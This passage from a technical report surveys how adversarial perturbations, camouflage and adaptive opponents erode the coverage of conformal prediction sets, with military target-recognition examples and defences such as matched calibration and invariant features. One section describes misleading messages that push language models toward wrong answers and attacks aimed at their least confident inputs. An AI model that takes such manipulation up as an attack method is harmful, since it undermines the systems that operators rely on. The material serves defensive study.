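Many experiments use CIFAR photographs, which are 32 × 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to eight steps. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ₂ length of the change is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. An ℓ₂ budget of 0.125 is about 14 times smaller and, if spread evenly over the photograph, changes each value by about 0.6 of a step.

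### Why a perturbation raises the score that the threshold tests

Attack algorithms usually search within the budget for the change that most increases the classifier's loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. The LAC score of the true label is 1 − p. Both rise when p falls, so an attack designed for ordinary classifiers also works against prediction sets, even if the attacker knows nothing about conformal prediction. The threshold is set on clean calibration data and doesn't change, so coverage falls by the share of inputs whose scores the attack pushes above it.

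The classifier gave the earlier photograph of a tank probabilities of 0.62 for tank, 0.25 for carrier, 0.09 for truck and 0.04 for car. Suppose a perturbation changes these to 0.10, 0.75, 0.11 and 0.04. The tank's LAC score rises from 0.38 to 0.90, above the LAC threshold of 0.85, and the LAC prediction set becomes {carrier}. Its APS score rises from 0.62 to 0.96, just below the APS threshold of 0.97, so the APS set still contains tank, along with carrier and truck.

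A weaker perturbation might leave the tank at 0.20 and raise the carrier to 0.70. The top label would be wrong, but both methods would still include the tank in their prediction sets. Accuracy can therefore fall without a loss of coverage. If every prediction set includes the top label, coverage is at least as high as accuracy and can be much higher.

### Clean calibration data and attacked field data

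Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, were the first to measure the failure. They split held-out images at random into two halves, computed the threshold from one half and attacked every image in the other. The attack required full knowledge of the network. They repeated the split 50 times at a nominal coverage of 90%, with these average results for LAC on ResNet networks:

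| Images | Classes | ℓ₂ budget | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.125 | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.125 | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.25 | 38.0% |

The prediction sets missed the true label for 62% to 73% of images instead of 10%. Coverage on CIFAR-10 also fell to about 30% with VGG-19, an older network design, so the result does not depend on one architecture.

These perturbations carried less than a ten-thousandth of the energy of a typical CIFAR image. In the radio study by Zhang and colleagues, random noise at least as powerful as the signal left LAC coverage at 40% to 57%. The data and networks differ, but the contrast is large enough to show that the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. Designers therefore learn little about how coverage holds up under computed perturbations by testing a system in heavy noise.

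Gendler and colleagues restored the nominal coverage with randomized smoothing, which averages each score over many noisy copies of the input. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) refined the method. However, such defences enlarge the prediction sets.

### Attacking the calibration data as well

The budgets in these tests were small. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* that researchers usually test CIFAR defences with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, four times as large. In their own experiments, they used stronger standard attacks, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But they attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images, which kept the two exchangeable. The experiments therefore measure how useful the prediction sets remain under matched calibration,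 and can't show how far coverage would fall under an unexpected attack.

On perturbed images, coverage hardly fell for networks with ordinary training, but their average prediction set contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 labels. On clean images, the same networks' sets had averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, made the prediction sets much smaller. The results below are for APS under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

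| Images | Classes | Accuracy under attack | Coverage under attack | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.8% | 93.3% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 24.9% | 92.0% | 14.3 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 257 | 43.4% | 94.4% | 23.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 23.3% | 91.9% | 17.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the top label was wrong for three in four images, but the sets contained the true label for 92% of them. MART, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack on all four collections but also enlarged the average set on each. On the bird images, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 24.0%, while the average set grew from 17.8 to 25.0 labels.

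Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the designer knows the attack in advance. That is a strong assumption in war, where the designer would have to guess both the kind of perturbation and its strength.

### Guessing the wrong strength

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025, revised 2026) measured what happens when the designer guesses the kind of attack correctly but its strength wrongly. They used ℓ∞ perturbations and the LAC score on four image datasets, with a ResNet-50d and a vision transformer. They computed one threshold from images attacked at strength 8 (a budget of 8/255) and another from images attacked at strength 16. They then tested each threshold at strengths up to six steps below and above the one used to compute it.

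The table shows coverage on CIFAR-100 images for a ResNet-50d with ordinary training. Nominal coverage is 90%. A dash marks a combination outside the tested range.

| Strength in the field | Threshold from strength 8 | Threshold from strength 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | – |
| 8 | 90.7% | – |
| 10 | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| 12 | 84.4% | 93.9% |
| 14 | 81.2% | 92.0% |
| 16 | – | 90.6% |
| 22 | – | 85.3% |

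Coverage fell by almost 10 points when the designer calibrated for attacks of strength 8 and the opponent used strength 14. Calibrating at strength 16 prevented that loss, but coverage fell again when the opponent used strength 22. For this network, calibrating with a stronger attack gave higher coverage at any given strength of the opponent's attack. The gain had little practical value, because the prediction sets contained on average between 71 and 90 of the 100 labels.

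### A range of strengths that moves with calibration

Suppose a designer will accept coverage between 88% and 92%. For small attacks, a short calculation gives the range of field strengths that keeps coverage within those limits. Let k be the rate at which the true label's score rises with attack strength, and g the density of scores near the threshold. Calibrating at strength ε_cal raises the threshold by about k × ε_cal, and a field attack of strength ε_field raises the scores by about k × ε_field. Therefore

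field coverage ≈ 90% − g × k × (ε_field − ε_cal)

Coverage stays within β of 90% as long as ε_field differs from ε_cal by no more than β/(g × k). Calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range upwards without widening it, because the width doesn't depend on the calibration strength. Qian and Xing derive a width with a different constant factor, but it doesn't depend on the calibration strength either.

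The formula treats g and k as constants, but they vary over large changes in attack strength. In the table's experiment, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% at strengths 7 to 9 with the first threshold and at strengths 14 to 18 with the second. This range of strengths moved as predicted, but it also widened, because further increases in strength did less damage once strong attacks had already defeated the network. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, the range moved from 4 to 10 up to 13 to 18 and became slightly narrower. The range therefore does not reliably widen, and where it did, the prediction sets were often close to useless.

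A transformer adversarially trained at strength 12 on CIFAR-10 had unexpectedly lower coverage under a weaker attack. The threshold from strength 8 gave 90.0% coverage at strength 8 but only 70.7% at strength 2, so an opponent could have lowered coverage by attacking less strongly than the designer expected. Against a field attack of strength 10, raising the calibration strength from 8 to 16 reduced this network's coverage from 91.2% to 88.8%, which contradicts the general claim that coverage rises with calibration strength. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50d networks on CIFAR-10, coverage fell as the field attack grew stronger, as expected.

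Label leaking, a known fault of adversarial training, could explain the transformer's behaviour. An attack algorithm uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern. When the pattern is weak, the network can no longer do this. The transformer's average set at strength 16 contained only 1.03 labels, which seems too small to reflect real robustness, since the adversarially trained network of Liu and colleagues produced sets of 2.5 labels at half that strength. If label leaking is the cause, coverage might fall much further under a different kind of attack than it did in these tests.

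### What protection costs on clean inputs

A threshold computed from attacked data applies to every input, including unaltered ones. On an unaltered photograph, the labels that the higher threshold adds are nearly always wrong.

Qian and Xing did not test their thresholds on clean images, but images perturbed at strength 2 are nearly clean. On those, the ResNet-50d in the table covered 96.8% of CIFAR-100 images with an average of 82 labels per set. A commander who prepares for a strong attack therefore gets large label sets every day, whether or not the attack comes. An opponent might benefit just by convincing the commander that such attacks are likely.

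Adversarial training tends to make a network less accurate on clean images. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the basic form gave 68.9% accuracy on clean images and 24.9% under attack. The MART variant was 2.5 points more accurate under attack (27.4%) but 9.2 points less accurate on clean images (59.7%).

Protection with a mathematical guarantee can require even larger prediction sets. Massena and colleagues built sets for ImageNet that keep at least 90% coverage against any perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 0.02, less than a tenth of the limit in Gendler and colleagues' ImageNet test. The sets contained an average of 111 labels out of 1,000 and covered 97.4% of test images. At the same limit, a competing method based on randomized smoothing returned all 1,000 labels.

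### A limit on the loss for every budget at once

A designer can also keep the threshold unchanged and calculate how low coverage could fall. But the designer does not know the opponent's budget, and a limit calculated for a budget of 0.1 no longer applies if the opponent uses 0.15. Massena and colleagues solve this with a curve that gives the minimum coverage for every budget at the same time.

If a network has a known limit on how far an attack of a given size can raise a score, its worst-case coverage at each attack size can be estimated from m held-out examples. Subtracting an allowance for sampling error gives a lower bound on coverage that holds for all attack sizes at once with probability 1 − δ.

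In the running example, worst-case coverage is 78% if an attack can raise scores by at most 0.10, and 60% if it can raise them by up to 0.45. With m = 5,000 and δ = 1/10,000, the values Massena and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the allowance for chance is about 3 to 4 points at these coverage levels, so the guaranteed minimums would be roughly 75% and 56%. For ImageNet they used 35,000 held-out images, which reduces the allowance to between 1 and 2 points.

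The curve holds however the opponent chooses the perturbation, even if they know the network and the threshold. This makes it stronger evidence than a test with one attack algorithm, because a better algorithm may reduce coverage further. On CIFAR-10, the limits for these specially built networks were less pessimistic than those a general verification program produced for a conventional network.

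An opponent could exploit two conditions of the guarantee. Massena and colleagues computed it only for ℓ₂ budgets, so a designer who expects ℓ∞ perturbations would need another calculation. Their proof also requires that the inputs, before the attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An opponent who both repaints the vehicles and perturbs the images can therefore push coverage below the curve.

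### Attacks that make the prediction sets too large

An opponent can make a prediction set useless while leaving the true label in it. Suppose a perturbation changes the tank photograph's probabilities to 0.31 for tank, 0.28 for carrier, 0.22 for truck and 0.19 for car. With a LAC threshold of 0.85, all four labels enter the set. This counts as a success in the coverage figure because the set contains the true label, but the operator learns nothing about the vehicle.

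Measuring coverage cannot reveal this attack because coverage depends only on the true label's score. The attack raises the probabilities of wrong labels until their scores fall below the threshold and they enter the prediction set. If an opponent did this to every image, measured coverage could rise to 100%. An evaluator would have to report set size alongside coverage to notice the damage.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called OPSA (optimal size attack). Against several defences, OPSA created more uncertainty than the other attacks tested. Training a network with OPSA made it more resistant to both OPSA and other attacks.

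The threshold limits how large LAC sets can grow. With a threshold of 0.85, a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. Because probabilities add up to one, at most six labels can qualify, even in a system with 1,000 labels. With a threshold of 0.99, each label needs only 0.01, and as many as 100 can enter. A designer who raises the threshold to protect coverage therefore allows this kind of attack to produce larger sets.

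Matched calibration can also cause an attack to enlarge the prediction sets instead of lowering coverage, as it did for the networks with ordinary training in the tests by Liu and colleagues. They also tried an attack that spreads the probability as evenly as possible over the labels. On CIFAR-100, with adversarial training and matched calibration, coverage under this attack was 90.5% and the average set held 23.8 labels. An ordinary attack with the same search procedure and budget gave practically the same figures. An opponent may therefore need no special method to make the sets large when the designer has calibrated for attacks.

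The two kinds of damage have different uses in war. If the set omits the true label, a tank can be reported as just {carrier}, and the operator has no reason to look again. A set with every label warns the operator that something is wrong, but a person or another sensor must then identify the target. Several hundred such images an hour could overwhelm the analysts.

### From image files to vehicles and radio waves

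In all the experiments above, the researchers changed pixel values after a camera had recorded them. An opponent can rarely access those values and usually has to change the vehicle or the emission instead. The change has to work despite differences in distance, viewing angle, lighting and sensor noise, and it can't be fitted to one image. Opponents also need to know a good deal about the classifier, although some can learn it by querying the system.

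Paint, however, is not subject to a limit on how much each pixel can change. It can turn a white panel black, a change of 255 steps, although it can alter only the vehicle and not the sky behind it. The coverage losses measured in image files are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the losses a physical pattern could cause.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a different sign they had chosen. This worked in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, so accuracy on the video frames was at most 15.2%. The team did not compute prediction sets, so coverage could have been anywhere from that accuracy up to 100%, depending on how much probability the classifier still gave to "stop sign".

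Changes to a radar image file are harder to reproduce on a physical object, because the radar computes each pixel from many echoes and an attacker cannot set one pixel by painting the object. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng and colleagues (2022) therefore restricted their perturbations to patterns that a few additional reflecting objects would produce, and found that these could mislead target classifiers. Such patterns are more realistic than free changes to pixels, but Peng and colleagues simulated the reflectors and measured the effect on classification, not on coverage.

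Radio signals are closer to the digital experiments, because an opponent can transmit an added waveform and the ℓ₂ budget limits its power. This is because the waveform's squared ℓ₂ length is proportional to its energy. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, added computed perturbations directly to recorded signals and found that these reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy much more than conventional jamming of the same power did.

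Transmission through the air weakens this advantage. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2020) compared an attacker who has direct access to the classifier's input with one who has to transmit. Modulation classifiers were still vulnerable to transmitted perturbations, but effects in the receiver could make the attack much less effective. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal also has to keep its message readable for the intended receiver, so the study measured the share of bits received wrongly, a drawback that attacks on photographs don't have.

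These physical and radio studies show that accuracy falls, but the measured losses of coverage come from digital attacks on photographs and, in Li's experiments, on network traffic. A team with recordings of stickered signs or perturbed transmissions could calculate the coverage loss without a new kind of experiment. It would need only the classifier's probability for the true label in each recording and a threshold computed from clean recordings.

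## What changes when the opponent can study the system and respond?

An army that throws nets over its tanks and lets each net hang at random is altering its vehicles by a fixed rule. A designer can restore the coverage guarantee against it by calibrating on vehicles under the same nets. This calibration does not restore the guarantee against an adaptive army, which changes its nets in response to the classifier. Such an army might capture a drone that carries the classifier and rearrange the net on each tank until the drone stops reporting a tank.

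### Why matched calibration works against a fixed rule

If the designer obtains the opponent's nets, hangs them in the same haphazard way on 99 calibration vehicles, and computes the threshold from those images, this matched calibration restores nominal coverage. Li proves this for network traffic, and the same proof works for vehicles.

1. Let x₁ to x₁₀₀ be the bare vehicles, y₁ to y₁₀₀ their labels, and ξ₁ to ξ₁₀₀ the random draws that determine how each net hangs. The vehicles are exchangeable. The draws all come from one distribution and are independent of each other and of the vehicles. Reordering the 100 triples (x, y, ξ) therefore leaves their joint distribution unchanged.
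2. Each netted image is T(xᵢ, ξᵢ), where T is the same function for all 100 vehicles. Applying one function to every member of an exchangeable sequence keeps the sequence exchangeable.
3. The classifier and the score are fixed, so the 100 true-label scores are exchangeable too.
4. By the ranking argument, the 100th score is among the 90 smallest with probability at least 90%, so the prediction set contains the true label at least that often.

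The changes can be severe. Even a perturbation that an algorithm computes separately for each image meets the conditions if the designer runs the same algorithm on the calibration images. This is why coverage held up in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the designer has to know the rule, including its strength, although Qian and Xing's tolerance band allows for small errors in strength.

### How a search breaks the proof

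Suppose the opponent tries 20 ways of hanging the net on vehicle 100 and keeps the one that gives the true label the highest score. Each calibration vehicle had only one random try. The draw ξ₁₀₀ is now the worst of 20, while ξ₁ to ξ₉₉ are ordinary draws, so swapping vehicle 100 with vehicle 1 changes the joint distribution and line 1 fails. The other three lines are still valid, but the sequence they apply to is no longer exchangeable.

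How far coverage falls depends on why the system misses vehicles. If every vehicle has an independent 10% chance of being missed each time someone rehangs its net, the chance that it stays covered through 20 tries is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the system always misses the same 10% of vehicles, however their nets hang, the opponent gains nothing by rehanging them and coverage stays at 90%.

A designer who knows all the opponent's options can compute the true label's score under every option for each calibration vehicle and keep the highest. These worst-case scores are exchangeable with the field vehicle's worst-case score, which therefore falls at or below a threshold computed from them at least 90% of the time. The true label's score under the option the opponent picks cannot exceed the worst-case score, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

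*Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, which is to compute one threshold for each attack on a list and take the highest. This protects coverage if the opponent uses the same listed attack on every input, but it can fail if the opponent chooses an attack for each input separately, because three attacks that each defeat a different 10% of inputs can together defeat 30%. The paper also treats the choice of classifier as a game in which the opponent tries to make the prediction sets as large as possible. On medical images, the defender's best strategy was often to use a single robust classifier rather than alternate between several.

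### Random changes to network traffic

Li's experiments compare the two kinds of opponent on intrusion detection. Li trained language models to read a written description of each network connection and assign it one of five labels, such as denial-of-service attack. An attacker can directly change some features of a connection, including the number and size of packets sent. Li changed these features at random by up to 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale, then recalculated the quantities that depend on them, such as the packet rate. The altered records are internally consistent, but Li did not check that real traffic could produce each of them.

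The table shows coverage for LLaMA3-8B at a nominal level of 95%, averaged over three runs, each with 300 calibration and 300 test connections. The left-hand figure in each cell is for the smaller changes.

| Dataset | Threshold from unaltered traffic | The same, with density-ratio weights | Matched calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9%, 83.7% | 89.6%, 89.7% | 94.6%, 94.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0%, 36.1% | 38.6%, 35.3% | 95.0%, 96.8% |
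| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0%, 8.0% | 50.6%, 50.9% | 96.7%, 94.2% |

Coverage fell to 8% on one dataset even though nobody had aimed the changes at the classifier. Doubling the size of the changes made little difference. As in the radio study, weighting the calibration data did not restore the target coverage. The weighting was also unreliable. On RT-IoT2022 with the larger changes, three runs of the same procedure gave coverage of 16%, 73% and 64%.

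Matched calibration restored coverage to about 95% in every case, but the prediction sets were useful on only one dataset. On HIKARI-2021, they nearly always contained a single label. On CIC-IDS-2018, they contained an average of 4.2 of the five labels after the smaller changes and 4.5 after the larger ones, so an analyst learned little more than which label was least likely.

This difference comes from how the model ranked the labels, because a new threshold can add labels to the set but can't reorder them. After the changes, the true label was always among the model's top two on HIKARI-2021. On CIC-IDS-2018 it was among the top four only 92% of the time, so even a set that always listed four labels would miss the 95% target. On RT-IoT2022 the model ranked the true label first for 15% of connections, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five labels.

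Some classes were still poorly covered after average coverage was restored. Coverage of the worst-covered attack type was 48% on HIKARI-2021 and 60% on CIC-IDS-2018. Separate thresholds for each class, computed from altered traffic, raised these figures to 98% and 94%. Li found the same overall pattern with two other language models and with a classifier made of decision trees, so the losses don't appear to be specific to one model.

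### An attacker who can read the scores

Li then let the attacker search for damaging changes. In one version, the attacker generated 20 random changes per connection and used a separate model to pick the most damaging one. On CIC-IDS-2018, this reversed 66% to 72% of the classifier's correct answers. The threshold from matched calibration still gave coverage near 95%, because the prediction sets were already so large that the true label usually stayed in them.

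In the other version, the attacker could see the target model's own score for the true label and kept the change that raised it most. This reversed 78% to 83% of the correct answers, only somewhat more than before, but coverage fell much further, to about 87.5% for LLaMA3-8B and between 76.0% and 78.8% for Qwen3-8B, which is up to 19 points below the nominal level. Even with this low coverage, the Qwen sets were large, holding about three of the five labels after the smaller changes.

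If each connection had a 5% chance of a miss on every try, 20 independent tries would have cut coverage to 36%. The measured coverage was far higher, which suggests that all 20 tries failed on most connections. An attacker with more tries, or with the model's internal parameters, might reduce coverage further, but Li did not test either.

In war, an opponent always knows the true labels of its own vehicles. If it recovers a working classifier from a crashed drone, it can also compute the scores and search as often as it likes for inputs whose prediction sets omit the true label. Keeping the classifier out of enemy hands therefore protects coverage in a way that a better threshold does not.

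### Scoring only what the opponent cannot alter

Li's remedy for the searching attacker is to give the classifier only features that the attacker cannot influence. Let O(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can turn x into, and let φ(x) be the part of the input that the classifier reads. This remedy requires φ to have the same value for every input in O(x).

1. The score of each label depends on x only through φ(x), so replacing x with any altered version x′ leaves every score unchanged.
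2. Whatever the threshold, the prediction set for x′ is therefore identical to the prediction set for x.
3. The unaltered x is exchangeable with the calibration data, so its prediction set contains the true label with at least the nominal probability.
4. The prediction set for x′ is the same set, so it does too.

The guarantee holds however the opponent chooses x′, because no change available to the opponent affects the output. This is true even if the opponent knows the threshold, the calibration data and the true label.

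Li tested this on RT-IoT2022 with the attacker who reads the scores. Removing the features on the attacker's list is not enough, because other features depend on them. For example, an attacker who controls the number of packets also controls the packet rate. To find these dependent features, Li changed the controllable ones at random and removed every other feature that changed as a result.

| Features the model reads | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Coverage under attack |
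|---|---|---|---|
| All (three models) | 99.4–99.6% | 5–12% | 0.0–0.6% |
| All except controllable ones (LLaMA3-8B only) | 94.2% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| All except controllable and dependent ones (three models) | 85.7–92.2% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With both groups of features removed, none of the 180 attempts in the test changed a single character of the model's input. Removing them also lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points and left prediction sets averaging 1.1 to 1.4 labels. Keeping the dependent features raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by 8.5 points and lowered coverage under this attack by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Some designers would accept that tradeoff, although an attacker who searched more thoroughly might exploit those features further.

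The result is exact only for the features that Li assumed the attacker could change. The model still used the connection's duration and several counts of return traffic. A real attacker could probably lengthen a connection by pausing, and could influence the return traffic by making different requests. The 180 failures confirm that the software removed the right columns, but they aren't evidence that a real attacker would be unable to change the remaining ones.

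### Which features of a vehicle or emitter could qualify?

The most predictive features are often poor choices when attackers can adapt. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), a study that includes malicious PDF files, defines a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change by itself without breaking the malware. The part of the file that triggers the harmful code is likely to be conserved. The presence of an author name is not, even if it correlates strongly with malware, because attackers who leave that field alone out of laziness could easily change it. Statistical feature selection failed to find the conserved features because it relies on correlations in past data, not on what the attacker needs.

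A vehicle classifier makes the corresponding mistake if it recognises a tank by its paint. Paint, nets or covers can change nearly every pixel on the vehicle, so a network that reads raw pixels has almost no input that the opponent cannot alter. The designer would have to supply separate measurements that are limited by physics or the vehicle's purpose.

| Feature | What constrains it | What the opponent can still do |
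|---|---|---|
| Length seen from above | The hull cannot shrink | Add a longer cover |
| Weight, from tracks or ground vibration | Armour and a large gun are heavy | Load a truck with ballast |
| Engine heat | Moving a heavy vehicle releases a lot of heat | Redirect the exhaust, or park and cool down |
| Width of a radar's beam | Antenna size and wavelength set a practical minimum | Transmit a wider beam |
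| Interval between radar pulses | An echo from 150 km away takes 1 millisecond to return | Use shorter, varying intervals and sort out the overlapping echoes |

None of these is strictly unalterable, so Li's theorem does not apply to them directly. However, the opponent can change several of them in only one direction, and that can be enough to preserve coverage. Li points out that coverage also survives when a change moves the features but not the prediction set. Suppose no tank is shorter than 6.5 metres and covers can only lengthen a vehicle. A rule that excludes "tank" only when the target measures less than 6.5 metres will never wrongly exclude a covered tank, apart from measurement errors. The same rule cannot exclude "truck" for a longer target, because a cover can lengthen a truck too. A short target therefore gets the set {truck}, and a long one gets {truck, tank}.

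Such a classifier would probably lose more accuracy than Li's did, because so much of the information in an image is about appearance. It would also still be vulnerable to changes that do not alter any vehicle. The theorem assumes that the vehicles under the covers are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so its guarantee does not apply if the opponent sends more tanks or builds decoys.

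### Attacking only the vulnerable cases

An opponent who can study the system can choose where to attack. In one experiment, Hu and Su had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer questions from a science exam and from a test built around common misconceptions. When invented messages all gave the models the same wrong answer, average coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

They also averaged the four models' probabilities to form one system. The table groups the questions by the probability this system assigned to the correct answer before it saw any messages.

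| Probability of the correct answer | Coverage without messages | Coverage with wrong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of questions | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100.0% | 97.3% |

The second group lost the most coverage, 40 points, because its scores were closest to the threshold on the covered side, which is consistent with the loss identities. The lowest group had little coverage left to lose. Average coverage over all questions was still 76%, compared with 47% in the vulnerable group.

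Three of Hu and Su's attackers found vulnerable questions without knowing the answers. One used an outside model, and the other two could observe the system. One of these two first submitted the questions without any messages, then attacked the 10% on which the system was least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but average coverage across all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The other, who could see the prediction sets but not the scores, attacked the questions with the largest sets and reduced their coverage by 38 percentage points. Hiding the scores therefore does little to conceal which inputs are vulnerable.

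Hu and Su also tested a rule under which the system acts on its own when the prediction set contains one label and asks a person when it contains more. On 12% of the questions where the messages changed the top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the attacker's answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For a single larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%. Before it saw the messages, that model had been the most confident of those tested.

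Confidence also predicted resistance poorly among the smaller models. Before the messages, Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B gave the correct answer almost the same average probability. The messages lowered it by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under the messages was 90% for Gemma and 61% for Qwen.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored average coverage to 90% and brought the vulnerable group's coverage back to 84%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system could act alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 45% before the attack. Hu and Su doubt that designers could use this remedy in practice, because it requires examples of the pressure the attacker will apply. If the attacker can rewrite the messages after seeing the designer's estimate, weighting the old calibration data can't replace this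 remedy, because there is no fixed distribution to weight towards.

Attacking a tenth of a classifier's inputs can lower its average coverage by at most 10 points. An army that hides only its missile launchers from sensors could therefore defeat the classifier on the targets that matter most while average coverage stays close to the nominal level.

The size of these losses does not show how large they would be in a system that identifies military vehicles. The messages worked because language models tend to adopt an answer that others seem to agree on, and a classifier that reads a single image does not do this. Even if false reports from other sensors can mislead a system, the loss would depend on how much weight the system gives them. Hu and Su's attacker could also write any message freely, whereas an army has to paint, cover or move real vehicles and cannot try each disguise thousands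 of times.

### When both sides keep moving

A designer can recalibrate after each change, and the opponent can then change again. Suppose new camouflage cuts coverage from 90% to 60%. The designer needs D days to collect labelled examples and issue a new threshold, which restores 90%. The opponent needs another R days to notice and introduce the next camouflage, which cuts coverage to 60% again. If the same number of vehicles appears each day,

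average coverage = (D × 60% + R × 90%) / (D + R)

With D = 20 and R = 10, average coverage is 70%. Cutting R, the designer's delay, to 5 days raises it to 80%. This average over days can still overstate the share of vehicles covered, because an army is likely to save new camouflage for an offensive, when more vehicles appear. If 80% of the vehicles appear in the first 5 days, before the designer responds, the system covers only 66% of them overall.

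The opponent can change its camouflage again before the designer responds. If it does so every 15 days and the designer needs 20 days to set a new threshold, each threshold arrives after the opponent has dropped the camouflage it was made for. Coverage might then never return to 90%.

Most of the delay comes from collecting labels. Suppose the opponent changes camouflage every 50 days, confirming what a vehicle was takes 6 days, and 25 labelled examples arrive per day after that.

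| Labelled examples used | Days until the new threshold | Average coverage over 50 days | Standard deviation of true coverage after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7 | 85.8% | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 10 | 84.0% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 46 | 62.4% | 0.9 points |

If this designer followed the usual advice to collect about 1,000 examples, the threshold would be outdated for 46 of the 50 days. Issuing a rough threshold from the first 19 examples and refining it as more arrive works much better here, even though a single small sample may miss the target by several points. Online conformal methods, which adjust the threshold after each error, are also delayed because they need true labels promptly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) reports simulations in which coverage generally fell further after an abrupt change when the labels arrived later.

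Labels from the battlefield may also be biased, because armies confirm the identity of vehicles they have destroyed, captured or seen at close range, and those may be easier to recognise than the rest. If the designer can capture a sample of the new camouflage, matched calibration can avoid both problems. Putting copies of the camouflage on friendly or captured vehicles of known type could produce hundreds of labelled images in a few days.

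The designer should also keep the examples from earlier rounds. If each new threshold reflects only the latest camouflage, an opponent can return to an older, more effective one as soon as the threshold drops. Using the highest threshold from any round so far prevents this and forces the opponent to find a new camouflage each time. But the threshold then never falls, so the prediction sets grow with every new camouflage that works and stay large after the opponent has abandoned it.

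Whether such a contest can reach an equilibrium depends on how strongly the opponent reacts. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study systems whose use changes the data they receive, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. An equilibrium is a predictor that is already the best one for the data its own use produces. They assume that changing the predictor by some amount changes the data distribution by at most L times that amount in total variation distance.

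If L is below 1, the designer can approach the equilibrium by retraining repeatedly, then calibrate on fresh data from the distribution that the final predictor produces. This gives nominal coverage on that distribution. If the final predictor is within ε of the equilibrium, that distribution differs from the equilibrium distribution by at most Lε, so coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Lε. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and nominal coverage of 90%, coverage at equilibrium is at least 85%.

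The amount of data required grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. Each small error in the predictor changes the data, which changes the next predictor, and this feedback multiplies the error by 1/(1 − L). Reducing a statistical error by a given factor requires increasing the data by the square of that factor.

If L is 1 or more, no method with limited data can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment. The proof compares two environments that look almost the same. For example, suppose an image could show either a truck or a tank. One opponent always sends slightly more tanks than the classifier last predicted, and the other always sends slightly fewer. After many rounds, the image nearly always shows a tank against the first opponent and a truck against the second. If the difference in each round is small enough, the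 designer cannot tell which opponent they face, and only the set {truck, tank} guarantees coverage against both.

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the idea on credit records with simulated manipulation by borrowers. Coverage fell as the manipulation grew stronger when they used a threshold calibrated on the unmanipulated records. Retraining the model and then recalibrating it on new data kept coverage close to 90%, but widened the prediction intervals. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) also addresses people who alter their data in response to a model. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, its prediction sets keep their coverage under the worst plausible response, so they don't depend on the contest reaching an equilibrium, but they may be larger than necessary.

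The equilibrium theory fits a population of borrowers better than it fits an army. It assumes that the same predictor always produces the same response, but an army can invent a new disguise while the classifier stays the same. The theory also guarantees coverage only once the system is near equilibrium, and gives no minimum for coverage in earlier rounds.

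## Can testing or monitoring reveal that coverage has been lost?

A designer can respond to a new disguise only after noticing that the old threshold has stopped working, but the system's output may not change when that happens. Nobody can compute the coverage of the prediction sets without knowing what the vehicles really were. Until then, the operator still believes that the system misses one vehicle in ten, when it may be missing four in ten.

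### Set size as a warning sign

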